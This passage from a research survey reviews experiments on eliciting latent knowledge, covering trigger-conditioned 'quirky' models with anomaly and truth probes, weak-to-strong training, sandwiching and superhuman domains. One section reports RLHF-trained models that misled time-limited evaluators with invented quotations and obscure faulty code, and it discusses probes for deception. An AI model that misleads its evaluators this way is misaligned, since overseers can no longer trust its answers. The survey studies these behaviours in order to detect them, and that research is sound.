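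With the extra names, the results varied widely. The figures below average over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had not learned to treat the characters differently on hemisphere, so a low score is expected there. But it had learned to do so on population and sentiment, and detection was still near chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the distance between the model's average activations for the two kinds of character explained the detectors' performance well, and that this distance was smaller in Llama. If more capable models keep these averages closer together, detection may get harder as models improve, though two models are too few to show a trend.

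Johnston and colleagues also scored the questions on which the truthful and erring characters agree separately from those on which they disagree. A detector of false answers should do better where the characters disagree, because the erring character says nothing false where they agree. But 16 of the 18 detectors trained only on trusted examples did slightly better where they agree. These detectors seem to detect that the model is answering as the erring character, whether or not the answer is wrong. This isn't a failure for anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processing. But a developer using them would also have to throw out many correct answers, and couldn't tell from a flag which answers were false.

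The objection that a probe is only reading names applies much less to the truth probes. Every question in the Bob test contains the same name, so the name can't help a probe rank true statements above false ones. A probe trained only on questions with Alice's name also couldn't have learned that "Bob" means "reverse the answer".

The name could still make the probe's job easier by changing what the model learns. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer the same kind of question truthfully for one character and by a rule for the other. This strongly favors representing the truth in an accessible form and applying the rule late in the computation. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned on the full range of difficulty, so the truthful characters' labels also rewarded correct answers to hard questions. Nobody could supply such labels for questions beyond human ability. If the model were trained on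 only the labeler's answers to hard questions, training might not favor a separate, easily read representation of the truth.

Paulo and colleagues defend the setup by saying that the characters are stand-ins. Alice represents contexts in which people can tell whether the model is being truthful, and Bob represents contexts in which they can't. What matters is that a probe trained in the first kind of context works in the second. This is a fair reply to the objection that Bob doesn't resemble any real labeler. It leaves open whether real contexts would be as clearly separated as two names are, and whether the model would have had practice being truthful in both kinds. Johnston and colleagues, who describe their experiments as exploratory, concede that their tasks and triggers are simple and say that detectors may do no better than chance on real ones.

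For a test without the switch, the experimenter would remove the names and apply the rule to questions with some ordinary property, such as being about a less familiar country. The model would then have to learn to tell from the question itself when the labeler is wrong, as it would with a person who knows little about that part of the world.

### Telling the model how reliable its labeler is

If a model can tell a reliable labeler from an unreliable one, developers could deliberately use that ability. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does this by describing the labeler in every training prompt and then, after training, prompting the model with a description of a better labeler than any it was trained with.

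The main test used one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer to a sum, such as 3 + 4 = 8, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, must say whether it is correct. The labeler's suggestibility, s, sets how much reward the model gets for agreeing with a wrong answer. During training, s varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gives it as a percentage of the maximum.

| s | Percentage in the prompt | Reward for "You are incorrect" | Reward for "You are correct" |
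|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1 | 1.5 |

If the user had correctly said 7, agreeing would earn 1 or s, whichever is larger, and disagreeing would earn nothing.

At test time, the prompt gave suggestibility as 0%. The researchers compared this model with one trained without the percentages and one trained with shuffled percentages, which carried no information. Each result is the average of nine training runs that differed only in random seed.

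| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without percentages | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled percentages | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct percentages | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The two figures in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that false agreement is measured as a share of all questions. Since half of the proposed answers were wrong, the untrained model apparently agreed with nearly all of them.

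The 21.6% average combines two very different outcomes. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the percentage, and three kept the model's original tendency to agree. If those three stayed at about 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to keep from each run by testing at a suggestibility of 17%, well below the range used in training. A developer would need true answers to score against to make the same choice.

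A model of this size can almost certainly add two one-digit numbers, although the experiment doesn't measure this separately. The improvement is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed when the model reported it. It is weaker evidence about ELK proper, because the answers were never beyond the labeler. The reward favours the truth whenever s is below 1, which is half of the training range. Staying truthful at 0% was a short step for the model, because it had already learned to be truthful at percentages from 33% to 67%.

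The reward also explains why the comparison models barely changed. Without a usable percentage, a model can only respond to the average reward, and the average of s is exactly 1, so rejecting a wrong answer gets the same average reward as accepting it. Training gave these models no net incentive to become more truthful, so their failure doesn't show that they had learned to imitate a suggestible labeler. A stricter test would train only on percentages above 67%, where agreeing with a wrong answer always gets a higher reward, and then set the percentage to 0% when asking for the truth.

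The other experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained a Llama model on political writing from four slants, two progressive and two conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked the model for an unbiased perspective, which it had never seen in training. A judge model rated 64.8% of its pairs of responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without the slants named. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so naming the slants prevented only part of the drop. Even-handedness has no objectively correct answers to check against, and the judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training texts.

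The researchers discuss the worry that a model may treat a description as referring to evaluators it has already learned about, and so fail to extend it to one that doesn't exist. They think, but are unsure, that the model will apply even a hypothetical standard to some extent. This matters a lot for ELK because the method in effect trains a simulator of labelers and then prompts it to simulate a perfect one. The result is as good as a direct translator if the model bases the perfect labeler's opinions on its own best estimates. If it instead bases them on what a very well-informed person would say, it will still miss whatever no person could have known.

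### From simple rules to people's mistakes

People's errors don't follow one rule. They depend on the subject, the wording, how tired someone is and what the people around them believe, and many are nearly right. It is still unknown whether a reporter that resists Bob's errors would also resist these more varied ones.

Because Bob's rule is simple, results from it could mislead in either direction. A simple rule is easy to learn, so a reporter that ignores it does so even though following it would be an easy way to fit the labels. In that respect, a reporter might be less likely to copy people's errors, since copying them takes a detailed model of human judgement. Burns and colleagues ran a directly relevant experiment that varies how easy the errors are to simulate.

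On the other hand, a simple rule may be easy to tell apart from the truth. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn to answer correctly first and only then learn to answer differently for the erring characters. Such a model learns Bob's errors after it has already learned to represent the world. A language model learns people's errors from the start, from the same texts that teach it the facts, so its representations of the two could be much harder to separate. A probe that finds the truth behind Bob's answers has not been tested on this harder case.

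Experimenters could partly approximate human error by keeping the questions fixed and making the labeler's mistakes more realistic in stages. They could first add exceptions to the rule, then use several misconceptions that interact, and finally use wrong answers collected from real people. They would lose some control at each stage, because they know exactly how a rule answers a new question but have to predict or collect a person's answer.

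## Weak labelers: smaller models and people without the expertise

A labeler can also be wrong because it isn't good enough at the task. A small language model gets hard questions wrong, and so does a person who lacks the training or has only three minutes to answer. These errors are less artificial than Bob's sums because nobody designs them, but the experimenter has to collect them.

### Small models that label for large ones

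The cheapest version uses a small model instead of people as the labeler. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The larger model is the reporter, and a second copy of it, trained on correct answers, provides a ceiling for the reporter's performance. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

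The table gives the share of the gap between labeler and ceiling that plain fine-tuning recovered in each of their three families of tasks.

| Tasks | What the model does | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answers yes/no questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest reporters |
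| Chess puzzles | Gives the best first move | Close to zero with the smallest labelers, up to 40% or more when labeler and reporter are close in size |
| Reward modeling | Predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

With the labeler held fixed, a larger reporter recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on chess. Training in stages helped on chess, with the small model labeling for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled for the next. This did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modeling.

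The reward modeling results are the least useful for ELK because the answer key consists of people's preferences. A reporter that closed this gap would have gotten better at predicting what people like, which a human simulator could also do.

To discourage the reporter from copying wrong labels, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the model for being confident in its own answers. In effect, it changes the answer the model trains towards:

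target = (1 − α) × (labeler's probability of "yes") + α × (reporter's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

For the largest models, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the reporter leans towards "yes". At the start, the target is 0.3, which pulls the reporter towards "no". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pulls it towards "yes".

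The confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest labeler and the largest reporter. With a small reporter, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The improvement came mainly from the reporter copying fewer of the labeler's mistakes. In a few settings, the reporter agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

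But the confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the model already favors. If a model has become very good at predicting people's opinions, it may favor the answer people would give, and the loss would then push it towards the human simulator. The language tasks can't rule this out because people know the answers to them.

The large models had probably also been trained on people's correct answers to similar questions. One side experiment avoids this problem by using images. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled photographs for the newer DINO models, which had been trained on images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A probe on the larger DINO model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the 74.9%. This shows that a reporter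 can improve on its labeler even when the underlying model was never trained on anyone's answers.

### Errors that are easy to copy

How much a reporter improves on its labeler depends heavily on whether the reporter can predict the labeler's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error.

They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on simple science questions, which gave a list of numbers for each question. The labeler was a probe that could use only the first k numbers in the list, and the reporter was a probe that could use more. The reporter could therefore reproduce the labeler exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The labeler trained on 10,000 questions and then labeled 13,000 others.

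| Kind of error | How the labels go wrong | Result for the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly simulatable | The labeler makes its own natural mistakes | Hardly better than the labeler, and it agrees with the labels far more often than they are right |
| Random | The researchers flip correct answers at random until the accuracy matches | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Mixture | A labeler with 300 numbers makes its natural mistakes, then random flips add more | About as accurate as the labeler was before the flips |

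The mixture shows how a reporter can be more accurate than its labels without reporting anything the labeler didn't know. Suppose a labeler follows a habit that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and careless slips then flip 12.5% of its labels. The labels are right 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 72.5% of the time. A reporter that learns the habit and ignores the slips is right 80% of the time. If the ceiling is 95%, it recovers (80 − 72.5) / (95 − 72.5) = 33% of the gap, although it is a perfect human simulator and repeats every mistake the habit produces.

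Some of the gap recovered in the main experiments could be of this kind, since a small model's errors are presumably partly systematic and partly random. An experimenter could check this by training several small labelers on different samples and using their majority answer as l(x), which would remove much of the random error before scoring.

In another test, on the language datasets, the researchers started from correct answers and flipped as many labels as the small model got wrong. Their methods included flipping labels at random, on the longest questions, and on the questions the ceiling model most confidently got right. The share of the gap recovered varied widely, even though each set of labels was equally accurate. With a small model's real errors, the reporter often improved at first and later learned the errors. It learned errors on the longest questions much faster, while with random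 errors it often kept improving.

The most extreme test made imitation trivial by adding the labeler's opinion to the prompt. Each question ended with text such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", and the opinion always matched the label. Plain fine-tuning recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80%.

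Theoretical work has since linked the gains to disagreement between the two models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one earlier result, in which a strong model outperforms a weak one when it is unable to fit the weak one's mistakes. Another approach measures the misfit, which is how far the trained reporter's predictions are from its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality as:

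reporter's error ≤ labeler's error − (misfit − ε)

The leftover term ε disappears under ideal conditions. A perfect simulator has a misfit of zero, so the inequality doesn't promise it any improvement.

A reporter may be able to outperform its labeler without knowing more. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing explanations assume that the student (the reporter) has more capacity than its teacher (the labeler), trains with stronger or different regularization, or stops training early. The paper studies a simple regression problem with none of these advantages, in which the student trains to convergence on fresh inputs labeled by the teacher. In this setting, the number of labeled inputs matters. When the student has more capacity, both its capacity and the number of labeled inputs matter. If averaging over many labels can produce a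 gain on its own, the gain is weak evidence of latent knowledge.

Training on a weaker model can also do harm. In on-policy distillation, a student writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them piece by piece. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that copying a weaker teacher this way holds the student back and damages abilities it already had. The paper instead proposes applying the difference between a better and a worse small model to the large one. OpenAI used a different training method, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier gains, but it suggests that they depend on how the reporter learns from its labels.

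### Do small models make the same mistakes as people?

Burns and colleagues expect future models, trained on human writing, to imitate people more easily than their large models imitated small ones. Their results may therefore be too optimistic.

Their own measurements support this concern. Larger reporters agreed with the labeler's mistakes less often than smaller reporters did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This may be only because a small model's errors are increasingly unfamiliar to larger models, and there is no reason to expect the same of human errors. The trend therefore may not mean that imitation becomes less of a problem as models grow. The test with the labeler's opinion in the prompt shows that little of the gap may remain once imitation is easy.

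There is some indirect evidence that small models and people go wrong on different questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six test sets from the results of thousands of language models. They used the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that gives each language model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty βᵢ, chosen to fit the record of right and wrong answers:

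P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

These difficulties mostly had weak or near-zero correlations with human measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The strongest correlation was 0.56. A small model therefore probably fails on different questions than a person with little expertise would. The comparison doesn't include people's actual wrong answers, though, so it can't show whether the two make the same kinds of mistakes on questions they both fail.

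A direct test would be to have small models and people label the same questions, then train one reporter on each set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest something similar, in which eight-year-olds provide the labels for the strongest models.

### A model between non-experts and experts

If people are the labelers, the experimenter needs one group that knows less than the model and another that knows more. Cotra proposed this arrangement in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and called it sandwiching. Her example is medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any doctor, but it has also read outdated research and a lot of amateur opinion. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it by prompting or training it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors then grade the results.

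A commenter on the proposal thought the most likely failure was a system that looks good to its supervisors but isn't, because people can't reliably evaluate what it does. A reply endorsed a strict rule that the experts should be completely absent from training. In a reporter experiment, the same rule keeps correct answers from leaking into the labels.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while talking to a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialized subjects, and the rest came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

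| Who answers | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, people and the model were equally accurate alone but much better together. People and the model may have been wrong about different questions, or the conversation may have brought out knowledge that didn't appear in the model's answer to a single prompt. Participants said it helped to ask about each option separately and to start a new conversation each time. An experimenter who took m(x) from the model's first answer would therefore probably underestimate the model's knowledge.

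Bowman and colleagues acknowledge several departures from the full proposal. They did not train the model, they used existing answer keys in place of experts, and they showed participants the correct answer after each question. They also removed one of the five participants from each of the two tasks, because those participants beat the model without help, scoring 84% and 89%. Removing them makes sense if the labelers are meant to know less than the model. But it also shows how easily a knowledge gap disappears when labelers differ in ability, so an experimenter should measure the gap for each labeler.

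The next step towards a reporter experiment would be to train a model on the participants' answers, but the chat model's help would complicate this. Participants sometimes accepted its false claims when they sounded confident, and when the group's vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. If the reporter is built from the same chat model, some of the labelers' errors will also be the model's own, and those questions can't show whether the reporter gives the model's answer or imitates the labelers.

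### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

In practice, people more often rate a model's answers than write their own, so the model can influence its labels by making a wrong answer look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using evaluators with limited time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic score in place of their ratings.

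The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They trained one version on a score that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a score learned from general chatbot preferences. A third model wrote programs, and its score depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, and this score matched human judgments almost as well as two people's judgments matched each other.

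The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

| | QuALITY, specific score | QuALITY, general score | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
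| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the specific score, evaluators did worse than chance. After training, the models invented more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

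This kind of labeler has no fixed l(x), because the verdict depends on the reporter's argument. A question can become decisive during training if the reporter learns to produce a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. The experimenter should therefore collect new verdicts after training instead of reusing the earlier ones.

These experiments don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. Training could have favored arguments that people accept, whether or not the model could have found the right answer. The researchers tried a probe that had detected deliberately flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3% in a model trained to write them when given a trigger. On their own model, it was barely better than chance. They conclude that detectors built for induced deception may fail on deception that arises naturally, but the result would be the same if the model didn't know which of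 its programs were faulty.

The cause of the effect is also in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) review the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence not comprehensive, so the other results might still hold, but the original figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The evaluators' mistakes were still real, so an experimenter who only wants labelers that a model can fool might accept unrealistic training.

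### Labels for the easy questions only

The experimenter can keep weak labelers' mistakes out of the training data by asking them only questions they can answer correctly, and then test the reporter on harder questions that the labelers get wrong.

The evidence on whether such training carries over to hard questions is mixed. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles labeled with correct answers. They judged difficulty by the puzzles' ratings on the website Lichess, which are based on people's attempts. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

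According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that same year that this generalization from easy to hard problems may fail for models that generate answers but can work for reward models, which only judge them. The result for reward models is encouraging for ELK because many reporters only have to judge whether a statement is true.

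Kordi and colleagues think that earlier work overestimated the effect. They divided each of their six test sets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on all the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the distance grew, and at large distances the models often did worse than before training. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. However, each level contained about 75 to 1,200 questions, so the models had few examples to learn from.

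Their measure of difficulty also doesn't fit a knowledge gap. Their hardest questions are ones that most language models get wrong, so if a reporter fails on them, the model may never have known the answer. An ELK experiment needs questions that are hard for the labelers but that the model can answer, so human difficulty is the right way to choose training questions. Model difficulty is useful for removing test questions that the model doesn't know. The cases where training on easy questions made a model worse are more worrying, because before training the model could answer some of the test questions it then got wrong.

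Training on problems of mixed difficulty seems to help. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation on only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally gave worse results than using a varied set. But developers could not include correctly labeled examples of questions beyond human ability.

Even a reporter that does well on harder questions may have learned something other than honesty. GENIES ("generalization analogies"), a 2023 benchmark, tests for this. Researchers trained LLaMA models to judge which of two replies to an instruction was better, then tested them on 69 different shifts from the training data. Some shifts were large, such as from arithmetic to university mathematics, from English to Spanish, or from recalling facts to solving visual puzzles. Others tested whether the models had learned particular wrong lessons, using questions about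 common misconceptions or replies that flatter the user.

They scored each model by elicitation, the proportion of examples it judges correctly out of those it is capable of judging correctly. They estimated what each model is capable of with a supervised ceiling on the target questions.

The models averaged 85% on the large jumps but only 53% on the probing shifts, which is about chance. Models that did well on the large jumps still did badly on the probing shifts, and larger models improved only on the large jumps. The researchers conclude that the models had not learned to judge whether a reply follows the instruction. The models seemed to prefer replies that resemble ordinary internet text, and would have done better overall if their task had been to predict how likely each reply was to appear in such text.

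Difficulty alone doesn't make a good test. On a university mathematics problem, the right answer may also be the one that looks most like good writing, so a reporter can succeed for the wrong reason. A question about a popular misconception is more likely to be decisive, because what people often write about it is false. An experimenter using an easy-to-hard split should therefore look for hard questions with a tempting wrong answer that the labelers would give.

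GENIES can't show how often models learn to simulate their labelers, since preferring typical text isn't the same as predicting one person's answer. The two could be hard to tell apart if the labeler holds common opinions. Labelers who make uncommon but predictable mistakes would make this easier.

### Without an expert to supply the answer key

Most of the human labelers in these experiments work under an artificial handicap, and the experimenter gets the answer key by removing it, for example by giving readers more time or bringing in a doctor. This method doesn't work for questions that no expert can answer.

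*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that, as a result, overseers can't easily tell whether a system that seems to be misbehaving has failed or has understood something they haven't. Another AI could judge, but it would have to be reliably honest itself, and the survey reports growing evidence that current training methods don't achieve that.

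Some checks on a reporter don't require knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a good reporter should be able to disagree with wrong labels, give consistent answers, and need little change to the underlying model. These checks can rule out some bad reporters, but not one that simulates a thoughtful and consistent expert.

The other option is to extrapolate. An experimenter could use labelers at several levels, from schoolchildren to specialists, and measure the simulator share at each level while an expert key still exists. If the share stayed low as the gap between labeler and model grew, that would be some reason to expect it to stay low on questions beyond the experts' ability. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their evaluators' ability. In the small-model experiments, larger reporters recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess, so a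 trend measured on one kind of question may reverse on another.

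## Domains where models already exceed people

In a few narrow domains, models do better than any people the experimenter could hire. Labelers do badly there even when they try their best, so the experimenter doesn't need to create a knowledge gap by rushing them or denying them access to experts. The answer key must come from something other than human judgement, such as a written record, a game engine or a program that checks proofs.

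| Domain | Answer key | A question the key can settle | A question it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an author's gender | What the author reported | Did a man write this post? | What in the post suggests that? |
| Chess and Go | A strong engine | Does this move win? | Why did the player choose it? |
| Research mathematics | A proof checker | Does this proof establish the theorem? | How did the model find it? |

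### Guessing whether a man wrote a blog post

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of blog posts from an academic collection, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the researchers could check the answers. They chose this task because they wanted one on which models are far better than people.

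Five native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing labeled 100 test pairs and 48 training pairs. They were right 60% of the time on the test pairs and 53.8% on the training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model under test was a Llama model that had only learned to predict text. The researchers searched for a set of labels that the model itself found coherent, using this score:

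score = α × (sum of the labels' log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

The model computes the probability of each label given all the other labeled pairs, so the sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single pattern. The number α sets the weight of this sum relative to a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling each of the two posts as more likely than the other to be the man's. Without the penalty, the search could give every item the same label, because identical labels are also easy to predict. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds new ones and revises old ones. The model then trains on the finished set.

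| Labels used for training | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|
| The model's own, from the search | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o's | 77.0% |
| Correct ones | 80.5% |

Prompting the model with the annotators' labels didn't bring out its full ability. The model may have imitated the annotators' mistakes. But labels that are right 53.8% of the time provide almost no information about the task, and labels with random errors might have done just as badly. An experimenter could test labels with random errors, and could also check whether the model's errors fall on the pairs that the annotators got wrong.

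The annotators' errors may not be regular enough to imitate. The 53.8% figure matches 129 correct answers out of 240, five for each of the 48 pairs, so it is probably an average over individual answers. A reporter experiment should use the majority answer as l(x). If five people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time, which narrows the gap. If they share stereotypes, the majority's accuracy stays near 60%, and its mistakes are easy to predict.

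A reporter trained on the model's own labels has no human labeler to copy, but it could still learn to give the answers people would guess if those formed the most coherent pattern for the model. The record of correct answers rules this out here, because a reporter that gave people's guesses would score about 60%. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether the reporter was giving people's guesses. The search for coherent labels also fails when the right concept isn't salient to the model. For example, it did no better than chance when the researchers' hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun.

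The model may also have seen these blogs in training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had no access to Llama's training data, and their arguments against contamination concern their other tasks. If that data included the posts with their authors' profiles, the model could have remembered the answers instead of inferring them from the writing. The annotators would still know less than the model, but the model would have had practice in producing the answer. Posts written after the training cutoff would avoid this.

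### Questioning a Go player

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano suggested training one model to play Go and answer questions in English, then fine-tuning it to answer questions about Go positions. The labelers would hold back correct answers to one kind of question, as they do for tone in his translation example.

His sample questions differ in how far an engine could settle them:

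| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Is this group of stones alive or dead (can it avoid capture)? | An engine that plays the position out |
| Which piece breaks this ladder (a chase that normally ends in capture)? | Playing out the chase with and without each stone |
| What are your threats in a ko fight (a struggle over repeated captures)? | An engine can measure the cost of ignoring each threat |
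| What do you think your opponent will do? | The game record shows what the opponent did, and the player's own search shows what it expected |
| Which of these shapes is stronger? | Partly, by comparing results over many positions |

The experimenter uses the question about the opponent to ask directly what the player believes. If the player expected a move that the opponent didn't make, an honest answer will differ from the game record. The experimenter should therefore score the answer against the player's search, which is possible in few other domains.

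Christiano's main worry about the translation experiment was that a language model has already read many honest answers about French sentences. He thought it would be more convincing to have a model play the video game StarCraft and explain its play without having read anything about the game. Go has the same weakness as French, since people have written a great deal of commentary on it. An experimenter could change the rules of Go and let the model teach itself the new game, which has no commentary.

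### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for ideas that human chess players lack. They had to get knowledge out of a model without knowing in advance what that knowledge was, though they did not train a reporter to answer questions in words.

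They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a direction v that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones at every step t:

v · (activations on the preferred line at step t) ≥ v · (activations on a rejected line at step t)

They reversed the inequality for things AlphaZero was trying to avoid. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose one that uses few of the activations, to leave out irrelevant information.

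The remaining concepts then had to pass two filters. The first was whether a concept could be taught, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, improved on new positions after studying examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second was whether the concept was new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

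Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts, without any label or description of them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

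The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, given the small sample. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers had tested for general learning in the student network by also teaching it random positions from AlphaZero's games. A group of players taught the same way would have been a useful comparison.

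A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the model's best guess, m(x). The experimenter can read that guess from the board without asking the model anything. Checking whether the move is really best requires another engine or a much longer search.

The reasons for a move are harder to check. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In a later line, White gives up the queen and comes out better, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced.

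An engine can confirm this by evaluating the line with the pawn on each square, so provoking the pawn was a good reason for the move. But it may not have been AlphaZero's reason. Schut and colleagues wrote the explanation themselves, because their method produces examples without descriptions. A reporter that gave the same explanation might be drawing on AlphaZero's activations, or it might have worked out a justification from the moves, as a good commentator would.

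Experimenters can turn some questions about reasons into questions about behaviour. For example, "Would you still play this if Black couldn't advance the pawn?" has a definite answer. The experimenter can find it by changing the position and running the player again. Amateur labelers would often guess wrong, so such questions can be decisive.

### Consistency checks on superhuman players

Without an answer key, an experimenter can still look for answers that can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines such a check as a rule that if some questions stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q. For example, a team with a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must have at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the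 check doesn't show which.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any person, by comparing pairs of ratings that should be the same. The engine rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table gives the share of positions in which the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

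| Change to the position | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, and playing the move it recommended reduced them to 0%. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

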